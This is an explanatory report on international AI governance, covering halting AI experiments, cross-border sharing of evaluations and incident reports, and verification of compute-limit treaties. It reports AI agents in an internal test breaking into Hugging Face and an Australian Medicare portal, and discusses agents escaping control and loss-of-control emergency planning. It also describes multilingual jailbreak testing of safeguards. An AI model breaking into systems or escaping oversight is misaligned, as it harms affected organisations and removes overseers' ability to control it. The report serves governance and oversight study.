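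Withholding the method is reasonable if the method could break systems that people rely on, since replacing encryption takes years and an attacker might need only days to use a published paper. But banks and hospitals then have to spend money on advice they can't check. Governments could reduce this problem by letting an outside panel see the unpublished work and publish its conclusion, as the cryptographers did for Anthropic's work.

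The response to an earlier finding was much faster. On 28 July Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys, so a key that should take 2¹²⁸ steps to break would take about 2⁶⁴, which is within reach of a well-funded attacker. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com. They could act so quickly because nobody had deployed HAWK and no user had to change anything.

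### Who can order a halt?

Reviewers can judge a published attack on encryption that an AI model found, but they can't tell from it what else the model might find. If officials decided that the developer should stop using the model until they knew more, it isn't clear who could make the developer stop.

Governments have more power over products than over experiments. The European Commission can recall a model, and American export controls can cut off customers' access to one, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test, so there was no product to recall. The state reporting laws give officials notice of an incident but no power to stop a run, and the October practices are voluntary. The developer therefore almost always decides how to respond in the first hours after a warning about an internal experiment.

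A company should require as few people as possible to approve halting a run. If four people must approve, and each has an independent 90% chance of being reachable within the hour, the chance of reaching all four is about 66%. It would be safer to let anyone on duty stop a run and require an executive's approval only to restart it. Unnecessary halts would waste some computing time, but the company could review them later and adjust the rule.

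Planning for larger emergencies is less advanced. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, call for comprehensive emergency protocols for cases where people can no longer adequately constrain an autonomous AI system. Zhang and Kodama (2025), in *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, compared developers' safety policies with the four phases of China's emergency response framework. They found that the core of the policies corresponds to prevention and monitoring, not to the phases after an emergency has begun, when someone must direct the response. In *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, a writer with a background in humanitarian emergencies asks who would decide that an AI incident had become an international emergency.

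Exercises could expose these gaps cheaply. The agencies recommend drills of detection, response, recovery and reporting. The *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) from IQT, a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, warns that few organisations are ready for AI failures. IQT runs exercises in which staff talk through an invented crisis. In one, a data scientist finds bias in a tool used to judge whether a politically explosive video is fake. SANS asks companies whether they have rehearsed for a week with two or more serious incidents.

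Both are useful rehearsals for a company's staff, but neither would show whether a government could get a developer to stop an agent. An official could test that by ringing each developer's emergency number on a Sunday night, asking for a harmless practice run to be shut down, and timing how long it takes.

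## How do governments share findings with one another?

Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, but people use their models almost everywhere. A government therefore often depends on a foreign company or another government to tell it about a danger to its own citizens. Australia, for example, learned of the break-in at its Medicare portal from OpenAI.

Governments can exchange methods for testing models, test results, and incident reports. Methods are the easiest to share because they reveal little about any company. A test result may expose a weakness in a product, and an incident report can also lead to a lawsuit.

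| | What governments share now | What they mostly keep to themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Test methods | Published guidance, code and lessons from joint exercises | Classified benchmarks and questions about weapons |
| Test results | Scores for released models, sometimes without the models' names, and a few joint reports | Most results for unreleased models |
| Incident reports | Public announcements and informal contacts | Reports that companies file under national or state laws |

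### The network of institutes

In November 2024, government testing institutes met in San Francisco to launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) in late 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, with the UK as coordinator.

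The network now focuses on the science of testing. Britain and the United States had already dropped "safety" from their own institutes' names. A technical purpose probably makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to stay in the network.

NAAIMES members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance on best practice, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance covers automated tests of what a model can do, but leaves out tests of agents, safeguards and a model's tendencies, as well as the interpretation of results. The tests on which governments have agreed most fully would therefore have been the least informative about that summer's break-ins. The members plan to pay particular attention to agents next.

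### One model, three scores

Before the San Francisco meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same open-weight model, Llama 3.1 405B, on the same public benchmarks. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published their scores on two of them:

| Benchmark | Singapore | United Kingdom | United States | Reason for the differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
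| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 89.9%, corrected to 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% | How the software read the answers, and limits on their length |
| Reading, with some unanswerable questions (SQuAD2.0) | 77.5% | 73.3% | 82.7% | Different instructions to the model |

The British and American teams gave margins of error of about half a percentage point for mathematics, and Singapore's correction was more than ten times that size. These margins account for chance but not for software faults, so two governments can publish precise scores that disagree for reasons unrelated to the model.

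The reading scores differed because the teams chose different ways to run the test. The American team asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the other two teams used basic ones. If the three governments had agreed to treat any score above 80% as a warning, only the American result would have counted as one, even though all three teams tested the same model.

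Under the network's later guidance, evaluators should always score answers the same way, but they can adapt the instructions to each model if they want to know the most it can do.

The three teams found the cause of the mathematics gap by sharing code and logs and reading the transcripts together. They could do this because the model and the questions were public. Two governments that kept their questions secret might never discover that one of them had a bug.

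### Testing in many languages

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger exercise that Singapore led in early 2025. The exercise tested the safeguards of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Members helped translate more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks.

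Human graders found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. The published report doesn't say which model got which score, even though anyone can download both. Other governments therefore learned a good deal about testing from the exercise, but not which model was more concerning.

Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in languages other than English, and weakest against jailbreaks. A third AI model also graded the answers, and its grades differed from those given by humans in 18.9% of cases in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. It often accepted answers that began with a warning but then gave harmful advice.

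Local law and culture also affected the grading, because teams could define harm differently even when they used the same prompts. Canada's team translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers as they would apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. As a result, some prompts meant to test malicious use no longer did so.

In an exercise on AI agents published in July 2025, Singapore led the tests of fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in nine languages, and Britain led the tests of hacking. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% and 23% for the two agents in Singapore's part. An agent could also fail by refusing or botching a harmless task, so a failure doesn't necessarily mean that the agent did harm.

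Each agent attempted 156 tasks per language. With that many tasks, a pass rate of 40% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so many of the differences between languages could be due to chance. The AI graders added uncertainty because they disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the grader and language.

In the hacking tests, doubling one model's token budget from 2.5 million to 5 million made almost no difference, unlike in UK AISI's later tests of newer models.

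### Who runs the tests

Members don't contribute equally. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines every member's role in the three published exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the agent exercise, but there is no record of it running a model in any of the three.

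Canada has no recorded runs either, so national wealth can't be the whole explanation. The records don't show whether either country wanted a larger role. But the AI graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya had little control over the grading tools, even though its staff could best spot errors in Kiswahili.

Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise. This seems worth the extra coordination, because a country that can't repeat a test has to trust another government's result. The United States did not take part in the agent exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no later joint exercise.

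### Sharing between close partners

Smaller groups can share more. In late 2024 the American and British institutes published joint reports on their pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The network's published exercises include nothing comparable.

There is less public evidence of other pairs working together. Singapore announced a joint testing report with Japan in February 2025, according to its digital ministry (MDDI) in *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit*. The report probably described the network's multilingual exercise, not a separate arrangement.

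Cybersecurity agencies have a longer history of cooperation. On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) announced guidance on adopting AI agents, written with the NSA and the national cybersecurity centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The United States and these four countries have shared intelligence for decades. The six agencies advise organisations not to give AI agents broad access to sensitive data or critical systems, to monitor the agents continuously, and to manage their risks within existing security rules.

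This is good advice for a hospital or bank that buys an agent, but it would not have protected Services Australia, which had not adopted the agent that entered its portal. The public can learn from joint guidance what the agencies recommend, but not which incidents or test results they have shared with each other.

### A shared review and a shared form

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives governments a shared review of the scientific evidence. At a panel in February 2026, Bengio named the rapid rise of autonomous agents as a notable change since the previous year's edition, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026). A country without its own testing institute can use the review to learn which risks are supported by good evidence.

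The review draws on published research, so it can't include confidential findings. It also takes many months to prepare, which is too slow to warn anyone about an AI agent that has just escaped.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has worked on a common way to record AI incidents. In 2025 it proposed a reporting framework with 29 criteria, which countries could adapt to their own laws. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* reports that in February 2026 the OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, named coordinated transparency and incident reporting as among the most critical safety infrastructure to develop.

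A shared reporting form would make governments' reports easier to combine. Suppose the same fault in a model causes one near miss in each of twelve countries. Each government may treat its own case as a fluke, but anyone with all twelve reports would see a pattern. A shared form would not oblige anyone to report, and officials would still need to recognise when two countries have reported the same event, or they would count it twice.

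### Singapore's proposed pilot

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, September 2026), published by a group of leaders, asks governments to share reports of serious safety incidents. It also asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. The original signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, but the United States and China were not among them.

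Norway and Finland hosted a virtual follow-up meeting on 28 October with the Commission and 22 countries, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a pilot for reporting AI incidents, inspired by how aviation studies accidents and near misses.

The plan is still an outline:

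- **Who would report:** governments, businesses and other users of AI, all voluntarily. They could report serious failures and near misses that no existing law covers.
- **To whom:** Wong did not name a central office. Participating countries would agree on categories of incident and the details to record, then work out how to collect and exchange reports securely.
- **Who has joined:** no country is publicly known to have done so. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) says the hosts promised talks between experts but gave no timetable, and did not say that the pilot would go ahead.

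Asking users is the best part of the proposal, because most information about the safety of frontier models now comes from the companies that build them. Hugging Face, for example, could have warned other countries through such a scheme. But unless developers also had to report, the pilot would have done little for Services Australia, which apparently didn't notice its own break-in.

### The Paris declaration

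Twelve days after the virtual meeting, several governments and companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). They agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. If they do, this could fix much of the problem with anonymous scores.

The promise on incidents is weaker. The signatories "recognize the value" of aligning their classifications, sharing timely information about serious cyber and control incidents, and "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

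The Dutch government's copy of the declaration lists nine countries, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Singapore, Google and Meta are absent. The Canadian copy, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), has a slightly different list because the declaration was still open to new signatures. Only the Dutch copy includes verification among the areas that urgently need results.

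The French group CeSIA said the declaration lacks teeth, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The criticism is fair, because most of the text on incidents doesn't commit anyone to sending a particular report by a particular date. The term "control incident" could still be useful, because a shared definition like that of the American agencies would cover many events that state laws miss.

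### Why so little crosses borders

Secrecy limits what governments can tell each other about AI's most dangerous abilities. The American benchmark for hacking is classified, so officials probably can't discuss it with every member of the network. Canada's institute recommends that evaluators explain their purpose and methods but withhold dangerous datasets and details of jailbreaks. Governments could at least share their conclusions this way, although the recipient would have to trust that the test had worked.

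Promises to companies are another obstacle. Developers voluntarily give UK AISI access to unreleased models, and the European Commission can fine those developers. If British testers shared a worrying result with the Commission, the developer might refuse them access next time. The AI Act's confidentiality rules also restrict what European officials can share. Testing agreements could reduce the problem by naming the governments that testers may warn about an urgent danger.

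Legal definitions differ as well. OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the attack on Hugging Face, but California officials said the state's law did not require a report. If the two governments compared only the reports they had received, the attack would appear in the EU's reports but not in California's.

Countries with many users but no frontier developer have the weakest position. Singapore's digital minister warned in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo* (Teo, 2026) that countries may come to rely on AI systems they don't control and can't fully inspect. A country without a frontier developer can pass a reporting law, but it may struggle to enforce that law against a company with no staff or property there. Joining the network doesn't solve this. Australia has been a member since the start, but membership gave it no earlier warning of the Medicare break-in.

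A rule like one in international aviation would help governments share findings about AI. When an aircraft has an accident abroad, the country where it happened must promptly notify the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and the country where its operator is based. With AI, the developer's country would often have to do the notifying, because it may learn of an incident first. If a government learned that one of its companies' AI agents had broken into systems in another country, it would have to tell that country.

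## Could rival states verify each other's AI activities?

A government has little to lose by warning another country about an escaped AI agent, but it could lose a great deal by limiting its own AI development. If the United States and China agreed not to train models above a certain size, each would suspect the other of training them in secret, and a country that kept to the limit alone might give up its position in AI and get nothing in return. Each would want proof that the other was complying, but neither wants foreign inspectors in data centres that its army and intelligence services may also use.

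*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) compares the situation between rival states to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two sides would both gain from cooperating but can't trust each other enough to do it. Verification could help by making cheating visible. The hard part is that a country can show inspectors a data centre that follows the rules, but it can't easily show that it has no other data centre.

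### What an agreement could limit

| Limit | Evidence of compliance | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Size of training runs | Records of what the chips did, and reruns of samples | A secret run somewhere else |
| Number of chips | Sales records, a registry and physical counts | Smuggled chips, and old ones that nobody recorded |
| Kinds of use | Logs, and tests of the models in use | The same chips can do permitted and forbidden work |
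| Release of weights | Public downloads | Nobody can reverse a release, and a private copy for an ally leaves little trace |

Limits on how AI is used are especially hard to check when the user is a military. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as very limited today, and expect it to still be limited after five years of serious effort. Most detailed proposals therefore focus on training and chips.

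### Why compute is the usual handle

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI Models* (June 2025) lists checks based on computing power among the most promising approaches to verification. According to the summary in CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, computing power is physically traceable and harder to duplicate or hide than code or data. Most frontier models also depend on large data centres and on chips from a few manufacturers.

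The United States controls about three-quarters of the computing power of the leading AI supercomputers and China roughly 15%, according to a UN panel's estimate reported by The Next Web (2026). A deal between the two countries would cover most of the computing power at the frontier, at least at first.

Compute is easy to count, so anyone who knows how many chips a country has, and how long they ran, can calculate the most training it could have done. A chip that can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of NVIDIA's H100, spends much of its time waiting for data. At 40% use, it does 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. A training run of 10²⁴ operations therefore takes about 29,000 chip-days, or 1,000 chips running for about a month.

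Total compute does not measure what the model can do. It is a proxy for danger, and the relationship between the two changes every year.

### The numbers in a draft treaty

The most complete draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China, with these rules:

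- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need approval and monitoring.
- Nobody may keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, together outside a monitored site.
- Governments restrict research that would make AI more capable or the treaty harder to verify.

The treaty's limit is low enough that it would have banned the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

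The 16-chip allowance fits this limit fairly well today. Sixteen chips would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, but 18 days to pass 10²², where monitoring is supposed to begin.

Better algorithms would soon undermine the 16-chip allowance. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that pace, 16 chips could match today's 10²⁴ FLOP training run within a year if they started 18 months from now, and in about three weeks if they started four years from now. The draft therefore restricts research as well as chips.

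A factor of three may already be too low, because OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen quickly this year, though larger training runs could explain part of the drop.

Other drafts set higher limits. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, list four proposals with a strict ceiling: one at 10²⁴, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. The time a secret cluster would need to break each limit, at the same speed and 40% use, varies enormously:

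| Limit | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 10 months | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ | 79 years | 8 years | 10 months |

A limit of 10²⁷ operations is much easier to police because only an enormous site could break it quickly enough to be useful. But it would allow runs ten times larger than the 10²⁶ threshold in the American state laws, so it might permit the models that worry the treaty's supporters. It would also weaken over time. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, then in about six years a run of 10²⁴ operations will achieve what takes 10²⁷ now.

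*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a compute threshold that would trigger scrutiny rather than a ban. Above it, an international network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits of the model, the developer's security and its management, and could pause development if the risk were unacceptable. This would address the danger more directly, but rivals would have to agree on test results, and even friendly governments' institutes have obtained different scores when testing the same model.

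### Finding the chips

A registry would track each new AI chip from the factory to the data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is feasible because the supply chain depends on a few companies. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips.

Chips that companies have already sold are a bigger problem. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but the large data centres it identified house only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

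A thousandth of those chips would be enough to break the 10²⁴ limit in a month. Even a registry that covered 99.99% of all chips would miss about 2,000. At the price Scher and colleagues give for 2025, a smuggler could buy 1,000 H100s for about $31 million. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars to evade an agreement.

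Satellites can find large sites without anyone's permission. A site with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, a program that searches satellite images for data centres found every site in the sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

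Electricity records alone may not identify a data centre, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw nearly constant power day and night. The records also can't show whether a data centre is training AI or running climate simulations. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found no published study of how often power-based detection gives false alarms.

Satellites and power records start to fail below about 10,000 chips, but enforcing the 10²⁴ limit would require them to work at 1,000. The figure of 10,000 comes from a single public analysis, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, and intelligence agencies may do better. But the figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a determined state might conceal even 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the larger number would be difficult.

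### Checking what known chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to find out what the chips do. In a monitored data centre, they could count machines, seal them, install tamper-proof cameras and compare the cabling with the declared plans. They could also arrive at short notice to check a suspicious site. None of this needs new technology, but inspectors can't tell by looking at a rack of processors whether it is training a model or running one for customers.

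**Network limits** make some uses impractical. The commentary in *Article VII* of If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty explains that training with 2025 algorithms needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. Inspectors could therefore allow only slow cables. This check is cheap and a person can do it by eye, but researchers are working on training over slow connections. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that training across many distant sites will work almost as well as training in one place, in which case slow cables would achieve little.

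Programs can classify the work a data centre is doing from patterns in power use, network traffic and chip activity. Ansari reports that such programs have identified AI training with 95% accuracy. If they mistook 5% of ordinary jobs for training, a data centre running 1,000 ordinary jobs would produce about 50 false alarms. Nobody has systematically tested these programs against an operator who disguises training as something else.

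**On-chip meters** would count operations inside the processor. The H100 already has counters that can do this, but its designers meant them for finding faults, and an owner may be able to alter them through the chip's built-in software. One proposal would scatter 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, taking up less than 1% of its area. Each block would stop work when an allowance runs out. Another proposal would put a separate processor in a sealed case to monitor everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. Neither has a working prototype that a treaty could rely on.

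**Rerunning samples** checks whether a developer told the truth about a training run:

1. During training, the developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals and publishes a hash of each copy and of the data used in between.
2. Inspectors choose some intervals at random after the run.
3. A trusted computer loads the copy from the start of each chosen interval, repeats the training with the declared data, and compares the result with the next copy, allowing for small rounding differences.

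If a developer divides a training run into 10,000 intervals and lies about 5% of them, rerunning 60 random intervals gives about a 95% chance of catching at least one lie (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95) and uses 0.6% of the original compute. If the developer lies about only 0.1% of the intervals, the chance falls to 6%, so the method is poor at finding a small amount of forbidden data.

The trusted computer has to handle the developer's secrets, so Harack and colleagues suggest a neutral data centre that the two countries build and guard together, and that releases only the result of each check. Protected hardware with signed attestations could supply the evidence from the developer's own machines, or new devices could record hashes of all traffic on the developer's network.

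Even a perfect rerun can't show that the chips did nothing else. To check for that, inspectors use **compute accounting**, in which they estimate how much work a data centre could have done and compare it with the work it declared. A site with 10,000 chips delivers about 10²⁵ operations in a month at 40% use. If its owner claimed only 36% use, the four-percentage-point difference would be enough to hide a secret run of 10²⁴ operations. At a site with 100,000 chips, the owner could hide the same run by understating use by only 0.4 percentage points.

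No one can currently do accounting that precise. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists estimating how efficiently a job should run, and how much power it should draw, among the unsolved research problems. The paper concerns work on thousands of chips over several months, for which rough accounting would be much more useful.

### Is the technology ready, and will it come in time?

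| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | Usable now | They leave out chips that a developer or government owns itself |
| Satellites | Usable now for sites above 10 megawatts | Smaller sites look ordinary |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Usable with little preparation | They depend on how many people know, and on their loyalty |
| Network and power monitors outside the chip | Perhaps several months to build the devices; the analysis needs research | Nobody has tested them against a determined state |
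| New meters inside the chip | 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 years to spread | Each side must trust the chip's maker |

Harack and colleagues, who are among the optimists, judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but probably could after five years of serious effort. Their optimism deserves some weight because they assume difficult conditions, including fast progress in algorithms and a great deal of military secrecy. But their conclusion depends on governments agreeing to mutual inspection of all the relevant data centres, including small ones.

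Baker and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using a different argument. They describe six largely independent layers of checks: security features in the chips, network taps, power and other sensors, whistleblowers, interviews, and national intelligence. A state would have to evade all six to cheat undetected. If each layer independently had a 40% chance of missing a violation, all six would miss it only about 0.4% of the time. In practice, the layers are less independent, because an undiscovered site would evade every device at the known sites. They found a plausible answer to each obstacle, but expect that the technical layers could be circumvented until much more research is done.

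Others fear the tools will come too late. Ansari rated 20 hardware methods and found that the ones a treaty would need most, such as on-chip meters and cryptographic proof of training, are the least mature. Development and roll-out would take five and a half to eight years. Ansari warns that chip manufacturing may not stay so concentrated for that long, but Koopmanschap and Barten think it is unlikely to disperse in the coming years.

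Progress in algorithms may be the more serious problem. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, then after five and a half years one H100 could match the results of today's 10²⁴-operation training run in about ten weeks. On-chip meters might still help enforce a limit on very large runs, but they could not keep a low limit effective unless governments had also stopped research on better algorithms.

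Scher and colleagues also wrote that a halt should come before anyone trains a model that can substantially automate AI research. Once such a model exists, governments would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. If Anthropic's estimate of Claude's role in its research is roughly right, a treaty signed now would probably need these more intrusive controls, which its designers hoped to avoid.

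Cost is the least developed part of these assessments. Harack and colleagues leave open how much it would cost to fit monitors to networks everywhere. The largest expense could be lost computing power, since under the strictest plans inspectors would switch off any chips whose use they couldn't verify. At $31,000 each, 100,000 idle chips would be worth about $3 billion.

### The nuclear comparison

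People who propose AI treaties often point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear technology to weapons. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines what each of the agency's methods offers for AI.

Much of nuclear inspection carries over to AI. Countries declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and inspectors compare the declarations with measurements, seals and cameras. AI inspectors could treat chips in much the same way. Ansari also takes from the agency the useful standard that equipment doesn't have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves signs that inspectors will find. A country that breaks a seal then alerts the others, even if they don't yet know what it did.

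AI chips are harder to monitor than nuclear material. The IAEA has for decades treated 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, while the number of chips that matters for AI falls every year. Plutonium also gives off radiation that instruments can detect, whereas a chip that has just finished a forbidden training run looks the same as any other. Inspectors who recover stolen plutonium take it away from the thief, but if they seize chips, the finished model may already be on a hard drive in another country.

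An AI treaty would also differ politically from nuclear inspections, because it would have to bind the two leading powers first. Most IAEA inspections take place in countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers accept them only voluntarily.

The arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow are a closer match. Harack and colleagues cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which became possible after new ways of verifying missiles were developed. It let each side station inspectors outside a missile factory in the other's territory, which shows that deep rivals can accept intrusive checks. But the treaty banned a whole class of missiles, so finding a single one would have proved a violation. An AI treaty would leave millions of chips running legally, and any violation would be hidden among them.

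### Verification as surveillance

Some governments and companies would regard these checks as spying, and the UN brief predicts resistance for that reason. A network monitor that can show what a data centre is doing could also help someone steal a model. China would have particular reason to distrust a meter inside an American chip. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody can check the entire structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, so the buyer could never be sure that nothing else was hidden inside.

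The danger to citizens is at least as serious. The draft treaty would centralise computing, monitor training and track the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the skills to do forbidden research. Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse these powers, but argue that superintelligence controlled by a few people would threaten freedom much more, and that narrow legal powers, transparency and international control would reduce the risk of abuse.

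That reply is weaker for anyone who doubts that superintelligence is close or that the treaty would stop it, because they would be giving up privacy for a benefit that might never come. The two concerns about the treaty also make each other worse. As algorithms improve, inspectors have to watch ever smaller groups of chips to keep the same limit, and would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues say that this would be morally undesirable even if it worked.

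Baker and colleagues would verify only very large uses of compute. If a monitoring device can also shut chips down, they would require several parties to approve any action. Both safeguards seem right, but the first rules out a compute limit as low as 10²⁴ operations.

Whistleblowing is one of the few checks that could start soon, but an engineer who reported a secret state project to a foreign inspector might go to prison. Whistleblowing works least well in the countries that rivals would most want to check this way.

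### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

The United States and China have no such limit between them, and their leaders disagree about whether there should be one. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) reported before the leaders' September summit that each country saw the other as the problem. At the White House, President Xi Jinping called for AI to stay under human control, while President Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

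The summit produced a plan for a hotline between the US and China. Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the two governments would create a way to communicate about AI incidents, hold talks on AI in November, and sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The official statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence" and the Chinese one uses "AI".

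Trump rejected closer cooperation with China on AI. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said as the summit ended, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). Days later he said working with Xi on governing AI would hurt American companies (KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*).

The Trump administration was more willing to exchange information. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share good practice for testing advanced models before release. He also said the talks should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Nine days later in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, and Xi again urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global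 AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

These positions conflict less than they seem to. A hotline and a discussion of test methods don't need inspectors, because they don't limit what either country may build. Xi's speeches don't show that China would accept inspectors. A country that is behind gains more from a shared limit than the leader does, and it gives up nothing by calling for one until someone asks to see its data centres.

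The hotline could still prevent a dangerous mistake. Suppose an American company's agent breaks into a Chinese electricity network during a test. Beijing might mistake this for an attack by the US government. Washington could call promptly to explain what had happened and provide the agent's network addresses and the times of its actions. Chinese engineers could then check the explanation against their own logs.

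For a U.S.-China alert channel to work, officials on both sides need to know when to call, whom to call and what to include. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements left out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. Routine messages about minor incidents would build that habit and show each side what a normal warning from the other looks like.

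The US government also can't pass on information it doesn't have. OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents only after Hugging Face had announced it, and a Chinese electricity company might not announce an attack at all. Unless the country under attack calls first, a warning over the hotline could be delayed for as long as the slowest developer takes to detect what its agents are doing.
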